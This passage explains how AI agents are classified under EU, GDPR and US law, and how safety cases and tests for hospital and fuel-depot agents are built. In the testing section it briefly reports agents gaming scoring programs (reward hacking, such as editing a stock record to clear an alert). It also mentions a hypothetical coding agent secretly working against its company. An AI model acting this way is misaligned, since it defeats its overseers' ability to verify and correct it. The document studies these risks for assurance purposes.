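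The European Commission would assess an agent's components as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, so providers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. For example, one component might summarise records, a second rank patients and a third write letters. The Commission explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A reviewer of targeting software could use the same rule to assess an agent that picks targets together with the missiles that receive those targets.

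The draft is less clear about components that really are minor. One paragraph lets procedural parts keep their exemption if they are separable and provide no input to the decision. Another denies the exemption to any listed system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that condition. Read literally, the second paragraph would remove a duplicate-finder's exemption when it became part of an agent, even if its output affected no one. The first paragraph is more sensible, and the final guidelines should specify which one prevails.

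The European Commission has said little else about agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls the boundary between agents and other AI blurry and still evolving. It finds broad agreement only that an agent must process input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment. The Commission describes its thinking on regulating agents as preliminary. It says that autonomy and tool use can help decide whether the model underneath an agent poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the model's developer. Autonomy can therefore change a model's class under EU law, but it doesn't by itself change the class of a system built on that model.

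### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses "decision" in a sense closer to the everyday one. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has applied since 2018, unlike the main duties for high-risk AI.

An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for decisions that use health data, which require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If a person makes the decision, these conditions don't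 apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice partly closed a loophole in the word "solely", which seemingly let a company avoid the rule by putting one employee between the computer and the customer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

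The Court of Justice asked whether there was a decision, whether it was made solely by automated means, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

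The court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank, which did have to answer to the customer, wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated it. In a later case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

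The judgment is hard to apply because the court gave no percentage for "strongly" and a credit agency can't easily see how each lender uses its scores. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score could count as a decision at the first bank but only as information at the second. The agency would have to either monitor how lenders use its scores or treat every score as a decision.

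The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk because of its purpose, so a provider doesn't need to know how much weight a loan officer gives to the score, but under the GDPR the score's influence on the outcome has to be established case by case. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would reword it to let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

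### When decision-support software is a medical device in the United States

US law starts from a different question: whether the software is a medical device at all. Devices come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and many need its clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
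2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to "rely primarily" on it.

Software must meet every condition to be exempt. An agent that reads a radiologist's written report could be exempt, but one that analyses the scan is not, no matter how carefully a doctor checks the result. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt either.

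The condition about independent review matters most for the referral agent. A recommendation such as "Refer to cardiology, urgent" gives a doctor nothing to examine. The agent would need to show the symptoms, test results and guideline behind its advice, in enough detail for the doctor to reach a conclusion without relying on that advice. This is hard to do accurately with a language model, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. The FDA has also doubted that clinicians can review advice properly when a decision is urgent, partly because of automation bias.

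In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance. Under the 2022 version, it treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that software was directing the professional, and preferred a list of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This treats advice more naturally, since adding two bad options to a good one doesn't make a doctor more independent. But the guidance is only an enforcement policy. The four conditions in the statute are the same, and a future FDA could withdraw the guidance without going to Congress.

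Software that fails a condition is a device only if it also fits the general definition, which covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software for billing or scheduling appointments usually doesn't fit. An agent that only books the appointment a doctor has ordered could therefore be unregulated, even though it acts without anyone's approval.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

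In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, their access to government services, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

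Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI:

- test it before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor it for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer remedies or appeals to the people it affects
- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to put the seven practices in place and must stop using a system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, for instance if a practice would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems. Agencies don't have to apply the practices to systems that aren't high-impact, though other rules on privacy and procurement still apply.

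The Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own hospitals, and OMB presumes that many uses of AI in health care are high-impact. A veterans' hospital that used the referral agent would probably have to follow the seven practices from the day the agent began drafting. The agency could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the doctor's own examination was the principal basis for each referral and the draft a minor one. That argument would be more credible if the doctor wrote down an opinion before opening the draft.

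OMB can replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress. The current version replaced a 2024 memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety.

### The hospital agent under three laws

The results for the referral agent, in its original and its later form, are roughly these:

| Law | A doctor reads and sends each draft | The agent sends the letters itself |
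|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk, with duties from August 2028 if it is a medical device, or December 2027 if it is a listed use | Still high-risk, with the same start date |
| GDPR Article 22 | Doesn't apply to referrals that the doctor really reviews | Applies if the effect on the patient is significant, so the hospital needs explicit consent or a suitable law, plus safeguards |
| US device law | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Probably a device, because no professional reviews the advice before the agent acts |

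The agent's class under the AI Act is the same in both columns. European medical-device law generally requires an independent assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, which makes such software high-risk under the Act. The agent could also be on the Annex III list if its purpose is to triage emergency patients or judge who is eligible for public health care. The four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply only to the list, so they can't exempt a medical device. The Act requires that competent people be able to oversee the agent and override it, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every letter. Oversight and override become harder once letters go out automatically.

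The GDPR result is complicated because the patients who suffer most from a bad decision are those the agent doesn't refer. If the agent screens 1,000 records and drafts 80 letters, the doctor reviews those 80 and never sees the other 920. The hospital may think that a doctor makes every decision, when software alone has decided that 920 people need no letter. One could argue that these patients have lost nothing because their usual doctors can still refer them, but this is convincing only if those doctors go on examining patients as before and haven't come to rely on the agent to find the serious cases.

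In the United States, the company might argue that the specialist who receives the letter is a professional who can review its basis. But the specialist sees the patient only after the agent has acted, and doesn't see the patients it passed over. The argument could have some force if a specialist screened every record and could overrule the agent both when it selected a patient and when it passed one over.

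The answer changes if the doctor decides whom to refer, to which specialist and why, and the agent only writes up the decision and sends the letter. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and this version automates only execution. It would probably not be high-risk, would involve no automated decision about the patient, and would count as administrative software in the United States. The agent's permission to send letters makes little legal difference here, because the classification depends mainly on who chose the patient.

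The depot's rules, by contrast, require a safety case for any system that commits money without approval. An agent that carried out an officer's spoken instruction to buy fuel might not need one, but an agent that chose the fuel and placed the order would. If a hospital copied this rule but replaced "commits money" with "sends a letter", it would review the harmless typing system only if nobody had approved the letter, and it would never review the screening that came before.

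### Whether these tests reward a nominal human step

Critics of tests like Article 22 can make the following argument:

1. A law puts heavier duties on a decision if no person takes part in it.
2. Adding a person who clicks "approve" costs much less than meeting those duties.
3. So organisations will add the person and leave everything else alone.
4. The system will have as much influence as before, while the people affected lose the protection meant for automated decisions.

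At the hospital, a doctor who approves 120 drafts an hour has 30 seconds for each. An hour of the doctor's time costs far less than seeking the FDA's clearance or obtaining valid consent from every patient.

Since 2018, European data protection authorities have rejected the argument's assumption that a click counts as a person's decision. Under their guidelines on Article 22, an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

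The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found little evidence that the reviews were more than a formality, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. SCHUFA deals with a different situation, in which the person reviewing the system's output works for another company. The court there didn't need to decide whether the bank's employee was careful, because it treated the score itself as the decision.

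These replies depend on evidence about what reviewers do. If an authority relied on how often reviewers disagree with the machine, a hospital could tell its doctors to reject one draft in twenty. Doctors might then reject good referrals to meet that target, which would be worse for patients than no review. The questions about authority, competence and data are harder to game. But to answer them, an investigator has to visit the hospital or at least read its logs, and a patient who receives no letter is unlikely to start that investigation.

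American device law does the least to prevent rushed human review. Its exemption depends on whether the software lets a professional review the basis for its advice and on what the maker intends. If the agent displays good reasons and the instructions tell doctors to read them, it may remain exempt even at a hospital where doctors have 30 seconds per draft. The FDA could object if the company had designed or marketed the agent for that pace. Otherwise, rushed review is a matter for the hospital and malpractice law.

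The AI Act and M-25-21 give the human step little or no weight when classifying a system, so they avoid rewarding organizations for having someone simply click to approve its output. The drawback is that a hospital where doctors examine each patient before opening the system's draft gets the same class as one where they approve letters in batches, so the classification gives neither hospital a reason to invest in careful review. That incentive has to come from oversight duties, which someone must enforce.

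Because the AI Act's high-risk test doesn't depend on whether a person approves the output, a provider can't avoid the high-risk list by promising that a doctor will do so. It may instead be tempted to describe its product as preparatory and classify it as not high-risk. The provider makes that assessment itself, records it and enters the product in an EU database. The July 2026 amendment removed from that entry the provider's short summary of why its system is not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. An authority can still demand the full assessment, but a patients' group searching the database would learn which of the four conditions for exemption the provider claimed, but not why.

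## Safety cases for each class of system

The depot has to produce a safety case once its agent can spend money without approval. The required argument depends on whether the system advises people, acts alone or shares the work with them.

### How to build one

A safety case starts from a broad claim and works down to facts that someone can check. For the depot's agent, it might include these parts:

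| Part | Example at the depot |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent can place routine orders without causing a dangerous shortage or a serious overspend |
| Setting | Approved suppliers, peacetime demand and orders of up to £5,000 |
| Sub-claims | Its forecasts rarely fall short of demand, and it can't exceed its spending limit |
| Evidence | Two years of forecasts compared with actual demand, and a test in which the software blocked every order over the limit |
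| Defeater | The agent could split one large order into ten small ones |

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. The depot could answer this one by adding a daily spending limit. If it had no answer, it would have to make a weaker claim or disconnect the ordering tool.

The case also needs an argument to bridge the evidence and the claim (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). This argument is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A model that fails a set of hacking tests may still be dangerous if the tests were too easy or missed a type of attack, so the case needs reasons to think that neither happened.

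A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires every identified risk to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. For AI that replaces an existing method, the ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) suggests that it may be appropriate to show that the AI performs at least as well overall, provided the old performance targets are still acceptable.

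### Where safety cases are compulsory

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and British defence now relies on them heavily. A defence project should report on its safety case at least five times: in its full business case, and before system acceptance, user trials, production and entry into service. The size of the safety case depends on the system's complexity and risk. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) links the reports to approval points "where they are applicable", so somebody still has to decide whether a system needs one, and could decide that an agent that only gives advice does not.

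Carmakers need a safety case to comply with ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Another standard, UL 4600, sets out what a case for an autonomous vehicle should contain, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022).

It is less clear whether the law requires safety cases in English health care. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, apply to the makers of health software and to the organisations that use it. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the maker must share a clinical safety case report with the hospital, which then assesses the risks in its own setting. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls this "legally required". But its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*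 says that health bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" the standards. Recent changes to the law would let a future version oblige both health bodies and their suppliers to comply.

Many organisations neglect their duty to document safety, whatever its exact terms. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a survey of NHS bodies that were using 14,848 digital health technologies. About 70% lacked documented safety assurance, and only 17% were fully assured.

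Safety cases are mostly voluntary for the most advanced general-purpose AI. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, but companies can change requirements they set for themselves.

### The hospital discharge agent

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, describe an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital. A coordinating program divides the work among three smaller agents. One compares the patient's chart with pharmacy records, another deals with insurers and books appointments, and the third drafts instructions for the patient to follow at home. A "delegation policy" sorts their actions into three tiers:

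| Tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| Autonomous: the agent acts without review | Read the chart, compare medication lists, retrieve schedules |
| Advisory: the agent proposes and a person approves | Flag medication discrepancies, draft discharge instructions |
| Prohibited: the agent never does this | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |

The policy also requires the agent to stop if chart data is still missing after two hours, if a system it needs is unavailable, or if a clinician overrides it. When two of the smaller agents disagree, the coordinating program passes the conflict to a clinician instead of settling it. If the work exceeds a time limit, the program hands the case to the clinician on call.

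Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but haven't tested the policy on a real system. The policy as written describes a decision-support tool, because a clinician approves the instructions and signs the order. This is true even of the "autonomous" tier, which only lets the agent gather information. Moving an action from one tier to another could change the system's class and therefore its safety case.

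### The agent as a decision-support tool

With the policy as written, the hospital could make this top claim: *for adult patients on this ward, preparing discharges with the agent is at least as safe as preparing them by hand.* Two sub-claims would support it:

1. The agent's drafts contain few harmful errors or omissions.
2. Clinicians catch enough of the remaining errors before they approve the drafts.

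Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error and clinicians catch 80% of them, so ten errors reach patients. If 15 reached patients when staff did everything by hand, the top claim holds. But if clinicians on the night shift catch only 60%, 20 errors per 1,000 drafts reach patients at night, and the claim fails for that shift. The hospital could add staff, improve the drafts, or limit the case to daytime use.

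The hospital could test the agent's drafts by running it on old records with known discrepancies. Evidence of how well clinicians catch errors should come from ordinary shifts, perhaps with planted errors, because volunteers in a quiet room would probably catch more than a tired doctor with eleven patients waiting.

One defeater affects both sub-claims. If a medicine is missing from both the chart and the pharmacy record, the agent finds no discrepancy and produces a clean draft. A clinician who checks the draft against the same records finds nothing wrong either. To catch this error, someone has to ask the patient what they take at home.

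Arora and colleagues would require the agent to reduce both discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. This is a sensible test of whether the agent is worth using, but 90 patients are too few to show that fatal errors are rare.

### The agent as an autonomous platform

Now suppose a doctor still decides when patients can go home, but the hospital lets the agent send them their instructions without anyone reading them. The hospital can no longer rely on a clinician to catch mistakes. Its top claim might be: *the agent sends discharge instructions safely without a clinician's approval throughout its time in use.* The sub-claims change too:

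1. Within stated limits, such as adult patients with planned surgery and complete records, the instructions are acceptably safe.
2. If a case falls outside those limits, the agent recognises this in time and stops without endangering the patient.

This division comes from Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York. Many of its examples are cars, drones and robots, but its structure also suits software.

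The agent's limits are useful only if it can tell when it has reached them. It can't directly detect that a record is incomplete, so it needs a substitute measure. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that treats the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain. This works because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the car's limit. The hospital could similarly treat a record as incomplete unless a pharmacist had confirmed it that day. The rule would stop the agent in some safe cases, but that is better than letting it act on an incomplete record.

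Some limits are also vague. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and may not detect when sleet has become snow. A patient who was alert in the morning and slightly confused by evening poses a similar problem.

Stopping is often easier for software than for a car on a motorway. If a hospital agent stops before sending anything, the patient stays in bed and the hospital loses some time. But if it stops after telling the patient to start a new medicine and before sending the prescription to the pharmacy, the patient may go home without the medicine. The agent should complete linked actions together or not at all, and the safety case needs tests that interrupt the agent at every step.

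The hospital could also put simpler software around the agent. The UK Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends conventional safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. At the hospital, a fixed rule could block any message naming a medicine that isn't on the list a doctor signed. This rule is much easier to verify than a language model. The notice also warns that testing can't cover every foreseeable condition and is no substitute for careful development.

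### Errors over many steps

An agent that is reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole task. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

*p*ⁿ.

If an agent handles a patient's discharge in 20 steps, each with 99% reliability, and errors are independent, the probability that it completes every step correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 182 would have at least one error in their discharge. To complete all 20 steps correctly for 99% of patients, the agent would need about 99.95% reliability at each step, or one error in roughly 2,000 steps.

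Errors often aren't independent. A misread chart can cause errors in five later steps, so the same number of errors may be concentrated in fewer patients. If every error affected the same patients, 99% of discharges would be free of errors. A hospital that knows only the reliability of each step should therefore also measure the reliability of whole discharges.

Many errors are harmless, such as an awkward sentence in a letter. For the safety case, the hospital has to count the errors that could hurt someone.

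If a check after each step catches and corrects 90% of errors, the chance of an error-free discharge rises to about 98% (0.999²⁰). Arora and colleagues call for a check by a person or by fixed rules before the agent takes any action that changes something outside itself.

The timing of checks matters more for an autonomous platform than for a decision-support tool. With a decision-support tool, a clinician who reads the finished draft can still correct a mistake from step 12. If an autonomous platform sends the instructions at step 12, the patient may have read them before the next check.

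The number of steps also limits what a safety case can cover. If the hospital gives the agent ten more tasks at the same reliability, the chance of an error-free discharge falls from 82% to 74%, even though the agent is no worse at its original tasks.

### The agent as part of a team

In a third version, the agent and the ward's staff share the work and pass tasks back and forth during the day. The agent might book an appointment, ask a nurse to confirm that the patient has transport, and then finish the letter. The top claim now covers everyone involved: *the staff and the agent together discharge patients safely, including on the ward's busiest days.* It needs sub-claims such as these:

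1. Whenever work changes hands, the person or agent receiving it has the information, time and ability to continue, and it is clear who is responsible for each task.
2. Staff can keep up with the work the agent passes to them, and the team notices when the staff and the agent share a mistaken belief about a patient.

Hawkins and colleagues list several ways a handover to a person can fail. The person may need time to understand the situation. They cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. People also lose skills they seldom use. If the agent prepares 95% of discharges, junior doctors will get little practice before they receive the difficult 5%.

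A person can also take over when they shouldn't. The agent might leave out a painkiller because of a kidney test that came back an hour ago, and a doctor who hasn't seen the result could assume the agent made a mistake and add it back. A log showing that clinicians can override the agent is weak evidence of safety unless it also shows how often they were right to do so.

A safety case that looks sound for one patient at a time can fail when the on-call clinician has to take over several discharges at once. If each takes 15 minutes to take over, six handovers in an hour create 90 minutes of work. Handovers are likely to arrive together because the agent hands over any discharge that exceeds a time limit, and a slow records system delays many discharges at once. An average of two handovers an hour would not show these peaks.

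Shared misunderstandings are harder to find because nobody disagrees. Suppose a note records that a patient "stopped" a blood thinner, meaning only for the operation. The agent's summary lists the change as permanent, and the nurse believes it. The policy sends disagreements to a clinician, but the nurse and the summary agree, so it doesn't send this case. The team needs a separate source of information, such as a pharmacist who checks high-risk medicines with the patient or the family doctor.

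*JSP 936*, a British defence policy, requires project teams to analyse how people and AI divide the work in every mode and at every level of autonomy, to support safety cases and legal reviews. Training must include unusual cases that put the team under stress and force people to fall back on other ways of working. If people and AI learn from each other, the Ministry of Defence requires separate assurance for each team. By that reasoning, a safety case for one hospital ward wouldn't automatically cover the ward next door, even if both used the same software.

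The York method doesn't explicitly cover several autonomous systems that collaborate. Since the hospital sets the rules for the coordinating program and its three agents, it could treat them as one system. That becomes harder if the insurer has its own agent that negotiates with the hospital's.

### The model inside the agent

The hospital will probably buy the language model from another company. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without the hospital's control or even its knowledge, but that a traditional safety case assumes the system stays the same until somebody changes the design. After every model upgrade, Arora and colleagues would require clinicians' approval and new tests of the agent's tiers and escalation rules. The hospital can do this only if its contract lets it keep the old version until the tests are complete.

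A safety case for the model from the supplier would also help, because the hospital could use it as part of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) find in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that the leading developers don't currently make such cases available. They use the example of a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that operate near people. The concern is that the agent might secretly work against the company.

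One defence is to shut the agent down after detecting a problem, but Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges to this. The company may respond too slowly, the agent may become more capable while the safety case is still in force, and bad code may already be in robots that customers own. The hospital has a problem similar to the last one, because switching off the discharge agent doesn't recall instructions already sent.

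Feakins and colleagues think developers of advanced AI begin their safety cases too late. They say these cases typically justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence for their safety.

Engineers design an engine to a specification, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training it, as Lee and colleagues note. Careful training decisions therefore can't yet provide the same assurance as a well-understood engine design. The criticism applies more fully to the software around the model, because the hospital chooses the agent's tools, permissions and stopping rules and can record its reasons from the first day. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025)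 also favour a safety case that covers the whole system.

### Choosing a convenient class

The same people often choose the system's class, write the safety case's top claim and select the evidence, so they can build the case around the wrong class. For example, a hospital could let an agent send its draft instructions automatically, provide a screen where clinicians can choose to read them, and still write the case for a decision-support tool. The tests of the drafts might all be sound, but nobody would have examined whether the agent stops safely.

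A safety case can be biased without anyone being dishonest. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a summary of expert opinion, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case makes researchers look for reasons why a model is safe. Safety engineers use the related term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. AI could make the problem worse. Barrett and colleagues warn that a case written by AI can look coherent when nobody involved understands it. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, predict what the system will do and challenge the argument, but they haven't yet tried this on real decision-makers.

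The main reply is that a proper safety case has to state the setting it covers, which an outsider can check. If the top claim holds only when a clinician reads each set of draft instructions before it goes out, a reviewer can ask what happens when the clinician does nothing. If the instructions go out anyway, the hospital needs the evidence required for an autonomous platform. The reviewer can also check the logs for signs that clinicians aren't reading the drafts, such as opening a three-page draft for only four seconds.

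British defence guidance supports this approach. When a project goes ahead with limits on a system's use, the Ministry of Defence wants the person in charge to consider how users will learn about the limits, how to enforce them and whether they create new hazards. The guidance also calls for independent reviewers where necessary. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases and that a registry store the approved versions. A reviewer could then see whether a hospital had reclassified its agent from a platform to a tool without changing how it works.

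But this reply depends on having enough reviewers. The NHS bodies that answered the survey averaged one full-time clinical safety officer each, or roughly 70 digital technologies per officer. An officer with that workload is unlikely to read the logs of a system the hospital describes as a drafting aid.

The system's class matters less if the hospital's safety case covers every mode that staff can switch on. If one setting lets the agent send instructions unattended, the case should cover safe stopping even if the ward normally leaves that setting off. If the hospital doesn't want to do that work, it should have the supplier remove the setting.

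## Testing and evaluation for each class of system

Once the depot's agent can place orders on its own, the depot's rules require both scenario tests and a safety case. For the first six months, the depot tested only the accuracy of the agent's forecasts, which was too little even for a tool that only gives advice.

### Testing advice

Accuracy is the share of recommendations that are right. A busy officer will use the tool's stated confidence to decide which recommendations to check, so testers also need to know whether that confidence is well calibrated. If it is, about 90% of the recommendations made with 90% confidence will be right.

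A tool's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not show which recommendations most need checking. Suppose two tools each make 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The first gives every recommendation 90% confidence. The second gives 97.5% confidence to 800 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and 60% to the other 200, of which 80 are wrong. The tools are equally accurate and both are perfectly calibrated. Now suppose an officer has time to check 200 recommendations from each tool and catches every error among them. With the second tool, the officer can check the 200 low-confidence recommendations, which leaves 20 errors. With the first, every score is the same, so the officer has to pick at random and leaves about 80.

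Testers also have to watch people use the tool. In a reliance trial, they give officers a mixture of good and bad advice and record how often the officers follow each. This is slow with a good tool, because bad advice is rare. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who reviews 200 of them sees only 20 errors. If the officer catches 12, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%. Testers can plant extra errors, but an officer who finds a bad order on every page will probably start reading more carefully than usual, so it would be better to spread the planted errors over several weeks of ordinary work.

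### Testing an agent that acts alone

The depot could test its agent in a copy of the ordering system, with simulated suppliers and no real money. Some scenarios should simulate ordinary weeks. In others, a supplier might start listing oil by the case instead of by the can, or the connection might fail after an order goes out but before the confirmation arrives. An agent that didn't check whether the first order went through would then order the same fuel twice.

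Testers should check what the agent did instead of relying on its report. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, describes how its staff look for "reward hacks", where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly. At the depot, an agent could clear a shortage alert by editing the stock record, and a program that checked only whether the alert had gone would count this as a success. METR also found that agents score much lower when the assessment covers the whole result instead of only what a program can check.

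An agent can achieve its goal and still do damage, for example by cancelling a standing order for brake pads to free up money for fuel. To find such side effects, testers can compare the state of the whole system before and after each run, including records the agent had no reason to change.

Some faults appear only over long periods. An agent that orders 2% too much every week looks fine in a one-week trial, but after a year the depot has an extra week's stock.

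Testers should stop the agent at random moments, then record how many more actions it takes and what it leaves half finished. In a separate set of scenarios, they should take the agent outside its limits without warning to find out whether it stops by itself.

### Testing a team

A team trial runs the same tasks in three arrangements: staff without the agent, the agent without staff, and both together. On average, such teams do no better than the stronger of the two working alone, and testers need all three arrangements to tell whether a particular team does.

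Testers should also record who noticed each error. Suppose they plant 100 problems in the depot's orders, and the officer notes any concerns before seeing the agent's warnings:

| | Officer noticed | Officer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flagged | 55 | 15 |
| Agent missed | 5 | 25 |

The agent caught 70 problems and the officer caught 60. Together they caught 75 different problems, so the officer added only five to what the agent found. Those five could still justify the officer's time if one of them was an order for the wrong jet fuel.

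The 25 problems that both missed are more worrying. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed only about 12 (30% of 40%). The excess suggests a common cause, such as both relying on the same out-of-date stock count.

A narrower design can test whether a new model helps its users. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The depot could use this design before upgrading its model. However, comparing two groups that both have AI can't show whether people improve on what the AI would do alone.

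### Why a score in one class doesn't carry over

A model that answers questions about fuel well may still be bad at ordering it, because placing an order requires different skills. The model has to choose a tool, fill in the right fields, recognize an error message and decide whether to try again. The exam results a vendor may offer for a model therefore do not show that an agent built on it will work.

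The software around the model, often called a scaffold, can also cause failures. If it resends every request that gets a slow reply, a fuel depot may receive two tankers of fuel even though the model correctly made one request. METR chooses a suitable scaffold by trying agents on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, so its results apply to that combination of model and scaffold. A product that uses the same model with a worse scaffold may perform much less well.

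Permissions also limit what a test can find. An agent with read-only access cannot delete records, so a clean test result does not show how it would behave with permission to delete them.

General scores can be a poor guide even to office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own tasks. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

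Results also vary between jobs within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a study of how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. A manager who knew only the average success rate would trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with writing that code.

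Conversely, an agent that orders fuel reliably may be a bad adviser if it can't give the officer reasons to examine. A team's good result also depends partly on its people, so the depot should be wary of relying on an old team trial after its most experienced officer leaves.

### What a time horizon tells a reviewer

METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, is probably the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs:

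*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after that paper. By May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Tests designed for this year's model may therefore be too easy for next year's.

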